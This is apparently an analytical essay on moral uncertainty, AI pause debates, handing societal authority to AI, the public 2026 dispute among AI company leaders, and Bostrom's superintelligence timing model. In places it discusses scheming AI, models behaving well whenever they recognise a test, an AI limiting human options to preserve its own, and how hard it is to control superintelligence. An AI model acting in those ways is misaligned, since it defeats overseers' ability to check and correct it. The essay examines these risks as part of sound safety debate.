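Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that small differences would often matter a great deal. The essay calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach. It describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy, free lives, war has ended, nature is thriving and animals hardly suffer. Many people would be delighted with this future, but on some moral views it would fall far short of mostly great.

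A future society might be far too small for a total utilitarian, since the reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. Its treatment of digital minds could be another serious flaw, and no policy on them is safe on every reasonable view. If people own digital minds and switch them off at will, those people may be committing a wrong on an enormous scale. If digital minds get the vote and multiply quickly, they may soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values.

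Forethought uses a simple model to show how much damage a single flaw can do. The model multiplies independent scores, as in the earlier example of ten values, and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five scores, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. A future better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48. If that counts as the best realistic future, only about 1.5% of futures are mostly great.

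The model multiplies positive scores, so it covers only futures that are at least slightly good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that people could easily produce a future worse than nothing. Allowing for such futures would strengthen the case for avoiding irreversible mistakes. It would also make survival less valuable, since survival could turn out badly.

However, a future that scores only a hundred-thousandth as high as the best one may still be full of happy people, as one contribution to the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* points out. The scores are relative and depend on which gambles someone would take. Saying that common-sense utopia achieves less than half of the possible value means that one should prefer a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people would refuse that gamble without hesitation.

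Forethought calls a moral view "easygoing" if it rates a wide range of futures as close to the best, and argues that such views are hard to state consistently. Someone might think, for example, that good things stop adding much value once there are enough of them, so that one solar system of happy people is nearly as good as a whole galaxy of them. If bad things work the same way and count separately, one solar system full of suffering would cancel most of the good in a universe with happy people around 10^22 stars. That result is odd, but it could as easily be a reason to reject this way of counting as a reason to reject easygoing views.

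MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in *Convergence and Compromise* first raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. These figures are personal judgements, but they help explain why he thinks improving the future is a bigger problem than ensuring humanity survives.

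People often want humans to stay in charge because they expect that humans would converge with one another after reflection and that AI systems would not converge with them. Forethought finds this less likely than either broad convergence or almost none. Shared human tastes are too vague to lead everyone to one precise goal. Something about the world would have to cause that convergence, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and those arguments might persuade AI systems and aliens too. If this is right, people who think the target is very narrow have less reason to expect human control alone to reach it. Human control remains much more attractive to people with easygoing values, since most human futures might be good enough for them.

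### Moral trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in a minority of people who find the right values and bargain with everyone else. A collector who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can get most of them without being especially rich, because other owners care about them less. People can trade for moral reasons too. If Anna cares most about litter and Ben about recycling, he can stop littering in return for her recycling, and both will think the world has improved.

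Trades over the distant future could be much larger. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Groups can also sometimes share the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

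Trade works less well between people who want to use every galaxy for incompatible purposes, even if their goals look similar. Two groups that want to devote the universe to worshipping different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Threats are a more serious problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If people carried out even a few such threats, the harm might outweigh the good from all the successful bargains. Suppose 99% of resources go to good things and 1% to carrying out threats. If each unit of bad cancels a hundred units of good, the total is 99 − 100, or −1. Forethought is not sure that people could agree on a stable legal system that would reliably prevent such threats.

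Moral trade also requires many different people to hold some power. If a handful of people control everything, there may be nobody to bargain for the best values. A large majority could also outlaw what a minority values most. A morally uncertain person who finds moral trade promising should therefore care a good deal about who holds power when advanced AI arrives.

### From uncertainty to caution

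Lock-in is an event after which some values or institutions can no longer be changed. An AI that enforced its first goals forever would cause it, and so might a world government that nobody could remove. Waiting to learn is valuable only while people can still act on what they learn, so lock-in matters more to a morally uncertain person than an ordinary mistake does. The philosopher Toby Ord and MacAskill have both proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take time for a "long reflection" on what to do with the future. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill now recommends aiming for what he calls "viatopia", a temporary state of society from which people could steer towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what it looks like.

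Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, makes the argument from uncertainty without taking sides on moral realism. He finds it plausible that alignment will prove more forgiving than pessimists expect, and even that a strong form of realism is true and the orthogonality thesis false. But he argues that humanity should find out before launching a superintelligence, and should stop playing "logical Russian roulette". The roulette is logical because the safety of a launch depends partly on whether every sufficiently intelligent mind becomes good, and the answer to that question is already fixed, though people don't know it.

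As in the simple model of delay, someone who thinks convergence is more likely than not could still accept this argument. Dai's position therefore directly conflicts with treating a good argument for convergence as a sufficient reason to build.

Some supporters of a moratorium go further and argue that people must not build powerful AI until they know which goals are right to give it. Companies mostly try to make AI do what its operators intend, but nobody has established what the operators should intend. An AI that perfectly carried out the wrong intention could do more damage than any earlier technology.

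Requiring developers to solve ethics before they build powerful AI asks too much. People raise children and write constitutions without having solved ethics, and they know enough to rule out a great deal, such as torture for fun. Refusing to build AI is also a moral choice made under uncertainty, since it affects patients who might have been cured and future people who might have lived. Moral uncertainty becomes a strong objection when a choice can't be undone. If developers could build a powerful AI whose goals remained open to correction, they would not need a finished moral theory first.

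Unsolved philosophy may also make the technical work harder. *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* argues that a competent AI should be uncertain about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true, because the field is unsettled. Such an AI cannot be certain that it should serve humans, since objective morality might exist and might conflict with what humans want. It would be in a similar position to a thoughtful human, who the post says should gather generally useful resources and avoid moral catastrophes until philosophers know more. An AI that followed this advice would preserve its own options, possibly by limiting what humans can do.

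Training an AI to be loyal might therefore make it worse at philosophy. It could adopt antirealism because that view fits best with unquestioning service, or it could learn to hide its doubts. A reply to the post suggests dividing the work among systems, so that one studies philosophy without acting on it, another makes plans on behalf of people, and others follow instructions. This might avoid the conflict, though the reply expresses uncertainty about that. If it does not, alignment depends partly on progress in philosophy, and a year of purely technical work would achieve less than it seems to.

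### Whether reflection can wait until after superintelligence

People could build superintelligence before a long reflection, make sure it is aligned, and then reflect with its help. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that this plan faces a dilemma. If developers fix the AI's values permanently, they must get the moral questions right in advance. If they leave it corrigible, so that it does what its controllers want and lets them change its goals, whoever controls it first could use it to take over the world.

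One reader replies that an AI could refuse to help anyone seize power but accept changes to its values that came through a legitimate process and were approved by many groups. This would let society correct the AI while preventing any small group from doing so. The post's author answers that this still means fixing at least one value permanently, and that nobody knows how to do that reliably. Even the reader who proposed the idea thinks developers should pause or slow down significantly. Still, the dilemma is less strict than it first appears, because an AI could accept corrections from some sources and refuse them from others.

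Another reader thinks that once alignment is solved, the remaining difficulty is ordinary politics. On this view, an AI fully aligned with a person who cares about animals would care about animals too, so the outcome depends on who is present when the AI starts up. The author replies that power-hungry people would win the contest to be there. Dai adds in the same discussion that a superintelligence might be good at almost everything except philosophy, and could then lead even well-meaning owners into moral error.

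In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) explains why AI might improve more slowly at philosophy than at AI research. Trainers need to recognise good work to reward it. Experts can tell that Kant was better than an undergraduate, but they may not be able to tell whether he was better than Hume, and an AI would need to do better than either. AI systems will probably become good at AI research sooner because its results are easier to check. They could then produce superintelligence before anyone had made much progress in ethics. A critic of the post answers that a superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are. That may be so, but its philosophy could still fall well short of what people would need to make decisions about the whole future.

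If AI systems turn out to be bad philosophers, people may discover it too late. A comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* suggests that only a narrow path to a pause might then remain, in which the AI systems notice their own weakness and understand why it is dangerous. It would be safer to test for philosophical ability while people can still act on a poor result.

### How long people would need

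People who argue for a pause on philosophical grounds usually want a long one. Dai argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that some problems may have no acceptable solution without a pause of several decades. Protecting the welfare of AI systems may require an understanding of consciousness. Defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require an account of what makes philosophical reasoning good, and philosophers have made slow progress on comparable questions. Dai sees the shortage of competent professional philosophers as a sign that civilisation is not ready for advanced AI, and he rejects the idea that alignment researchers can settle these questions in the course of their work.

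Several people who replied to Dai think that no achievable pause would be long enough. One points out that people have been trying for centuries to make those in power act for the people they represent, so another decade or two may not help. Another doubts that ethics has a solution. If there is no correct system of values to discover, a government that promised to pause AI development until philosophers found one would be promising a permanent pause.

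An antirealist can still have reasons to wait, such as to understand their own values better or to reach a bargain with other people. These aims suggest that governments could end a pause once the main groups affected by AI had agreed on how to make decisions and correct bad ones, without waiting for a proof in ethics. This test would be hard to meet, but people could at least tell when they had met it.

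Some philosophical progress may also need better AI. Dickens considers developing AI to roughly human level, stopping there, and using it to work on the remaining problems. Human-level AI would be easier to control than superintelligence, and it could do a lot of thinking. But companies would have to stop just when they had the most to gain from continuing. Dickens concludes that anyone who prefers this plan should start preparing for a pause now. On balance he favours pausing, though he doubts both that governments can achieve a pause and that it would help.

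He has that second doubt because most people care little about the welfare of wild animals or AI systems, and factory farming continues despite a near-consensus among moral philosophers that it is wrong. A pause would do little good if people learned moral truths during it and then ignored them. An aligned AI might treat animals and other AI systems better than its makers would. But companies are trying to solve alignment and do little about most of these other problems, so there is less reason to expect those problems to be solved without a pause.

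### When delay closes options

A period of reflection can end in lock-in. Suppose people are 60% confident in one moral view and 40% confident in another, and a future guided by the right view is worth 100 while one guided by the wrong view is worth 10. Committing to the more likely view now has an expected value of 64. Reflecting for 50 years and then having an 80% chance of choosing correctly would raise that to 82. But during those 50 years, a dictator or a fanatical movement might take permanent control, leaving a future worth 10.

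| How often people would act on what reflection showed | Expected value with no takeover | Highest chance of takeover at which reflection is still worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 82 | 25% |
| Half the time | 73 | 14% |
| Never | 64 | 0% |

In the middle row, people who ignore the result stick with the view they started with. Over 50 years, a 25% chance of takeover is a little under 0.6% a year, and 14% is about 0.3% a year. The table leaves out the ordinary losses from delay, which would lower both limits. The table shows why WAM-convergence matters so much to the argument for caution, since people should run less risk to learn something that would move them less.

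Enforcing a pause could create some of that risk. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a halt would unacceptably raise the chance of a permanent worldwide tyranny. A government that can inspect every large computing centre on Earth could use that power to find its opponents as well as secret AI projects. The danger would be much smaller if several rival countries monitored a few thousand specialised buildings than if a single authority had access to everyone's computer. The longer the halt lasted, the more computers inspectors might have to watch, because better chips and methods would let smaller groups build dangerous systems.

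Using Forethought's illustrative figures, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would achieve 10% of the possible value on average. The expected value of the future is then 8% of what is possible. A pause that raised the chance of survival to 90% and changed nothing else would raise the expected value to 9%. But if the pause also strengthened bad rulers, so that a surviving future achieved only 8% of the possible value, the expected value would fall to 7.2%. Someone who cares mainly about how good the future is would oppose this pause, even though people who care mainly about survival would welcome it.

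Rapid development can also concentrate power. A company that reached superintelligence well ahead of its rivals might be able to dictate terms to everyone else, and its leaders' values could prevail for as long as its AI lasted. Fast development would not have this effect if several companies and countries advanced together and could restrain one another, while a slow project run by one government could leave that government in charge of everything. Someone who wants to keep options open may therefore care more about how power is distributed than about how soon superintelligence arrives.

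Pessimism about convergence can encourage people to seize power. Someone who expects almost nobody to come to share their values might think the future will be good only if they control it. Forethought answers that an ordinary person has little to gain this way. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would improve the future, by their own standards, by only about one part in ten million. They could probably do more good by acting as though broad convergence were possible and helping to bring about the conditions for it. This answer does not work for anyone who could multiply their power enormously, as the head of a leading AI company might. A leader who despaired of agreement would have a motive to race, and everyone else would have a reason to stop any one leader from winning outright.

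Trying too hard to avoid moral mistakes can also close off options. Forethought warns that a society could become so afraid of moral error that it turns meddlesome and paranoid, and loses the freedom and openness that moral progress requires. A long reflection would be a poor method of discovery if officials supervised it and decided which conclusions were safe.

### Which policy uncertainty supports

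Moral uncertainty supports a pause in AI development under three conditions. First, the next step would fix important values or give someone unchallengeable power, and nobody knows how to prevent this. Second, waiting is likely to bring something useful, whether moral knowledge, a way to keep AI systems correctable or an agreement about who may correct them. Third, the pause would leave power widely spread. If all three hold, a substantial chance that AI values will be bad is enough to justify a pause, even if that outcome is not probable, because people would permanently lose so much.

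Careful development is the better choice if the next systems are too weak to cause lock-in and people could learn something from them that they could not learn otherwise. Developers could test whether AI helps people reason about ethics or merely flatters them, and whether a model accepts correction from a legitimate process but refuses a would-be dictator. They would have to decide in advance which results would make them stop.

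A person might also support both policies in sequence, with careful development up to roughly human-level AI and then a pause, as in the plan Dickens considers. When to stop depends on how early the danger of lock-in begins, which is partly a technical question. Anyone unsure about the answer has a reason to stop early, because people can resume work later but may be unable to undo lock-in.

Uncertainty supports neither policy if extra time would not improve anyone's decisions, or if bad rulers are more likely to entrench themselves during a delay than a hurried launch is to lock in bad values. A person who expects delay to achieve nothing still needs a reason to favor acceleration, such as the lives AI could save if it arrived sooner. And if the main danger is that a few people will gain permanent control, dividing control over the most powerful systems among people who disagree may do more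 to prevent it than changing the launch date.

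## Giving authority to a trusted AI

Even people who favour caution usually assume that humans will go on making society's main decisions. Some AI researchers instead support an eventual handover, which means deliberately giving an AI system lasting authority over the direction of society. In November 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies argued in public about whether handover is desirable.

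Scott Alexander defended the idea in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism. Successionists want AI to rule the Earth even at the expense of human interests, which almost everyone in AI safety opposes. Supporters of handover still put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best, a view Alexander finds plausible.

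Supporting the transfer of authority to a trusted AI does not require believing that superintelligent systems will converge on benevolence either. Supporters expect good values to come from careful training, and they want people to check those values before giving an AI power. Someone could believe that most superintelligent systems would be monstrous and still want to give authority to one that had passed every test.

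### Degrees of handover

Alexander's essay describes five arrangements, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The names suggest very different amounts of power. The Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic, overthrew governments that it thought had betrayed the republic but did not usually run the country. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. The last arrangement has no such limits. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Alexander would prefer to let a godlike AI decide its own future and humanity's if people built one and satisfied themselves that its values were right.

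People can defend giving authority to an AI by comparing government to a service. Most patients would rather have a good surgeon than operate on themselves, and if an AI could run hospitals and the economy better than any politician, insisting on human rule might lead to avoidable deaths. In *Scoop*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) says that supporters make a similar argument about self-driving cars, which is that people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that these cars are safer than human drivers.

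But a patient who loses confidence in a surgeon can find another one, whereas handing authority to an AI is meant to last. A government also decides whose interests count when people disagree, and an AI's record of safe driving or accurate diagnosis is little evidence of how it would make that decision.

People might keep their parliaments and courts so that they could take power back from the AI. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* doubts that this would be enough, because institutions can continue to exist while losing the competence to resume control. People who only advise an AI and review its proposals get no practice at governing. They might therefore be unable to reverse a handover after thirty years, even if they could have done so in the first year.

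Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a handover to systems much weaker than a godlike AI. These systems would do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, and would also manage other dangers and make strategic decisions. The post recommends deferring to AIs only slightly more capable than this work requires, and only if they are not scheming (secretly working against the people who rely on them). Weaker systems should be easier to examine, but they would pass their authority on to successors that no human had examined. People would therefore have to trust the weaker systems' judgement as well as their motives.

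### How much checking handover needs

Suppose the future would be worth 70 if people stayed in charge with AI systems as advisers, 100 if they handed authority to a trustworthy AI, and 0 if they handed it to an untrustworthy one. Handing over authority is then the better choice only for someone more than 70% sure that the AI is trustworthy.

Suppose also that an AI has a 50% chance of being trustworthy before anyone tests it, and that a trustworthy AI passes the tests 95% of the time. The value of testing then depends on how often an untrustworthy AI passes.

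| Chance that an untrustworthy AI passes | Chance that an AI that passed is trustworthy | Average gain over keeping people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | None, because people should not hand over even after a pass |
| 30% | 76% | 3.75 |
| 5% | 95% | 12.5 |
| 1% | 99% | 13.9 |

The first row is plausible, because a model that seeks high marks will behave well whenever it recognises a test. Repeating the tests would not help much if the model recognised them every time. Better tests, such as ones that examine a model's internal activity, might take years to develop. But moving from the first row to the third is worth 12.5, which would justify a delay of up to 125 years at the simple model's original loss of 0.1 a year. For someone who counts only people alive today, and so puts the yearly loss at about 0.94, the same gain would justify a delay of up to about 13 years.

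The real loss might be smaller, because people can delay giving authority to an AI without delaying all the benefits of AI. An AI could help researchers find cures while humans still made the decisions.

Supporters of handover therefore usually have a reason to go slowly beforehand, and some of the best known do want a delay. Teslo thinks the most concrete account of handover is in *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. *AI 2040* proposes that humanity delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Alexander still supports a global pause too, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander objects to campaigners who rely mainly on SURA, which stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

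Pessimism about moral convergence among humans can make people more willing to risk giving authority to an AI, because those who expect little from human rule have less reason to go slowly. Suppose a future with people in charge would be worth only 10, close to MacAskill's estimate of the share of its potential value that a surviving humanity would achieve. Handing over to an untested AI would then be worth 50. Waiting for the tests in the third row would raise this only to 52.5, although better tests would be worth more if developers could repair an AI that failed and test it again.

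Competition from rivals can also lead a supporter of handing authority to AI to favor faster development. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes a "Plan C" that Alexander wants to keep available. Careful companies would build very powerful and dangerous AI as fast as possible, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful companies caught up. The post objects that this is practically the same as openly domineering plans to win the race, since both sides think they are the good guys and should get there first. Plan C makes sense only if careful companies cannot get time for safety work in another way, such as through an agreement to slow down.

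Giving authority to a trusted AI does not settle how fast AI development should go afterward. The AI would decide how quickly to build its successors, and people's views would matter only if it chose to consider them.

### Aligning AI with the good

An AI that governed on people's behalf might do what most of them currently want, or it might do what is good even when most of them want something else. Factory farming would probably continue under the first kind of AI, but the second might end it despite the objections of people who like cheap meat.

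An article in Forethought's newsletter argues for giving authority to AIs that reflect on philosophy. Its author thinks these AIs would be more likely than people to answer important moral questions correctly, which would raise the chance of a near-best future. The author also expects them to be less likely than humans or unreflective AIs to make terrible moral mistakes on a large scale.

The author argues that keeping humans in charge could disenfranchise far more beings than handing authority to AI would, in reply to the worry that the handover would disenfranchise humans. People who stay in charge may create enormous numbers of digital minds and give them no say. One way to hand over authority would be to grant AIs basic political rights. The author's argument depends on digital minds having interests that count morally. Even if they do, humans could protect those interests by law without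 giving AIs the final decision on everything.

The argument also assumes that developers can recognise good moral reasoning well enough to reward it, which Dickens doubts. If they reward conclusions they already find convincing, the AI may learn their opinions instead of discovering anything better. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1700 and see whether reflection led it to condemn slavery. If it did, that would be encouraging, though researchers would still be judging it by modern values.

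If moral antirealism is true, an AI aligned with "the good" might impose the values of whoever trained it. Even if realism is true, people would need more evidence before giving power to an AI that could overrule them for moral reasons than before giving it to one that followed their instructions and let them change their minds. Aligning AI with the good is therefore a reason to wait longer before handing over power, if waiting would produce that evidence.

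### The public dispute of 2026

In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticised what he called a "silent consensus" among people in AI that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force behind society. He said they share this view whether or not they think the outcome is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). OpenAI published a version of the lecture on its website on November 18 as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), in which Ball notes that the views are his own and not necessarily the company's.

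A week earlier, Teslo, a scientist and writer, had described similar resignation among people she met in San Francisco. One of them, who builds AI at a large company, told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. She estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She had been in the city for only three weeks, so the estimate looks like a personal impression. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world and how most of humanity could be said to have consented to it.

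On November 25, Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions in reporting a consensus among some Anthropic employees that people will end up giving authority to superintelligent AI, and that this would often be right as long as they do it safely. She also cited public remarks by Amodei, including one in February that people will want to "turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

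Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to "surrender human free will" to AI. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, arguing that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

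Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task from beginning to end. His examples of such tasks, reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many such cases and will save many lives. But he says companies may need to slow or stop some uses, to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing stronger systems by itself.

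Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. In a 2024 essay, for example, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. AI systems with that role would effectively be governing. But he offered this as one possibility, and added that the AIs' judgements could derive from human values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handover too, but in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) he finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The evidence that some Anthropic employees support handover is stronger than the evidence that Amodei does.

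His distinction is clear for a single car or drug, but less clear when AI performs most of the tasks of government. Suppose a minister spends eight hours a day approving an AI's recommendations. She has nearly five minutes for each if there are 100 a day, but less than six seconds if there are 5,000. At that rate she can no longer judge most of what she signs, even though nobody has changed the law or announced a handover. Castro quotes a similar worry from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

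Other executives publicly opposed handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

### Whether people could control a superintelligence

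On November 30, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's statement that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

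Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This concern has little to do with moral convergence. Someone certain that intelligence brings good values would still have to accept the limits, because good values would not restore human control.

The limits could rise as people became more capable or as confidence in safety measures grew. The second condition is hard to reconcile with Altman and Brockman's reason for having limits, which is that even perfect alignment is not enough to keep people in control. Greater confidence in alignment should therefore not by itself allow a wider gap between people and AI. The safety measures would have to help people understand and correct the more capable system. The pace of progress would then depend on people's ability to oversee AI, even if the AI behaved well.

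On the same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A speed limit gives people more time to adapt, but AI would still eventually leave them behind if it kept improving faster than they did. A limit on the gap between AI and people could prevent that, as long as every leading company obeyed it.

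Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI. As far as he can tell, every alternative to handing control to AI is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. He thinks most AI companies know that people do not want to hand over control, but can offer only appeals to democracy and the hope that wiser AIs will help find an answer.

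One reason to expect instability is that people who delegate more to AI may outcompete those who delegate less. Redwood Research expects that avoiding deference to AI will become increasingly uncompetitive as it improves, and that people will eventually be unable to control sufficiently capable systems. Mowshowitz quotes a similar comment from an OpenAI employee who writes as roon and says that organisations building advanced AI end up giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal.

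The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people can retain control. He wants them to use AIs to monitor other AIs, and to keep aligned AIs far enough ahead that misaligned ones can never endanger the world. Mowshowitz thinks highly of Barak's post but notes that Barak does not expect success on the current path. Barak's plan would work only if something limited how fast AI advances, and Mowshowitz says Barak has no good way to choose or enforce such a limit. The aligned AIs would also have great power over everyone's safety, so people would need a way to overrule them.

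Mowshowitz has not shown that a better plan is impossible, and he says it would be really good if someone found one. His own alternative is also vulnerable to competition, since a company or country that built superintelligence could overtake those that refrained. A ban on building superintelligence might still be easier to enforce than a plan for permanent control, because the plan's overseers would have to keep control of systems cleverer than they were.

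Altman and Brockman agree with Mowshowitz more than their companies' plans might suggest. Their statement commits them to not building superintelligence if doing so would inevitably end human control. They can keep developing more capable AI only while they have good evidence that people can still understand, correct and stop it. Alexander can accept that superintelligence would end human control and still want to build it, because he is willing to give up control to an AI if he has good evidence that he can trust its values. If either kind of evidence is missing when developers are ready for the next step, they have to wait.

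## Reasons for speed or delay that do not depend on moral convergence

People who agree on how likely AI systems are to end up with good values regardless of what developers do could still disagree about speed. They might differ over whose lives count, how quickly safety research advances, what rivals would do and how governments would enforce a pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom examines the first two, which can change the best launch date by decades.

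### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could find cures for all the diseases that kill them. Unlike in "Astronomical Waste", he counts only people who already exist, and he considers mainly the length and quality of their lives.

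He starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

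(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. At a risk of 50%, for example, people could expect to live another 700 years. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33%.

The figure of 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as the next year of life. Bostrom considers a discount rate of 3% a year. If death rates stay constant, 40 expected years are then worth about 18 years, and 1,400 are worth about 33. This lowers the limit to 44%, but it rises to 72% if life after the launch is twice as good as life now.

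People could also launch later, when safety research has made the launch less dangerous. Let p be the risk of launching today and r the rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Without discounting, the delay that gives living people the longest life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching now is best. Suppose the risk is 50% today and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, so that r is about 0.051. The expression is then 1.57, and the best delay is 8.8 years. By then the risk has fallen to 32%, and life expectancy, measured from today, has risen from 700 years to 774. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but the additional deaths from other causes before launch would outweigh the gain.

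| Risk of launching today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Launch now | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 10 years | 4.8 years |

Adding a credence c in convergence to this model multiplies the risk by 1 − c. When research removes 5% of the risk a year, launching now is best if today's risk is below 32%. Someone who thinks the risk would be 50% without convergence should therefore prefer to launch now once their credence in convergence passes about 36%. The threshold in the simple model of delay was 95%, mainly because that model assumed that a year's delay does very little harm.

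People who agree about moral convergence and about the risk from AI can still prefer different launch dates. If the risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, someone who expects to live another eight years should want the launch now, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date for society earlier.

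Some of his refinements favour more caution. Discounting at 3% lengthens the delay in the worked example from 8.8 years to about 15. Most people are also averse to gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though their average number of remaining years would be the same if they refused.

Bostrom bases his practical advice on a model in which safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself, rather than only its weaker predecessors, and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarizes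 as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests make the pause more valuable, provided that developers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

### Objections to counting only the living

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects that people care about more than their own wellbeing. He himself cares about future generations, which the calculation leaves out. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom does not discuss.

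Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström expects him to retreat to this disclaimer when people challenge his bold conclusion. In replies to other readers, Bostrom says he would not endorse the focus on existing people all things considered. He sees it as one of several moral views that share influence over a decision in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to work out what each view implies separately. He adds that governments already behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

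That is a fair description of most government spending, but the answer can change even if people care less about future generations than about their own. One reader suggested a case in which people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for everyone who comes later. In the worked example, they could then wait about 22 years instead of 8.8, which would cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

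Another objection starts from Bostrom's footnote saying that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. His first calculation therefore treats two offers as equally good. One is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. The other is to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live that long. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the second, because the survivors could have children. Yet most people would find the second offer monstrous, so the critic asks why anyone should accept the first.

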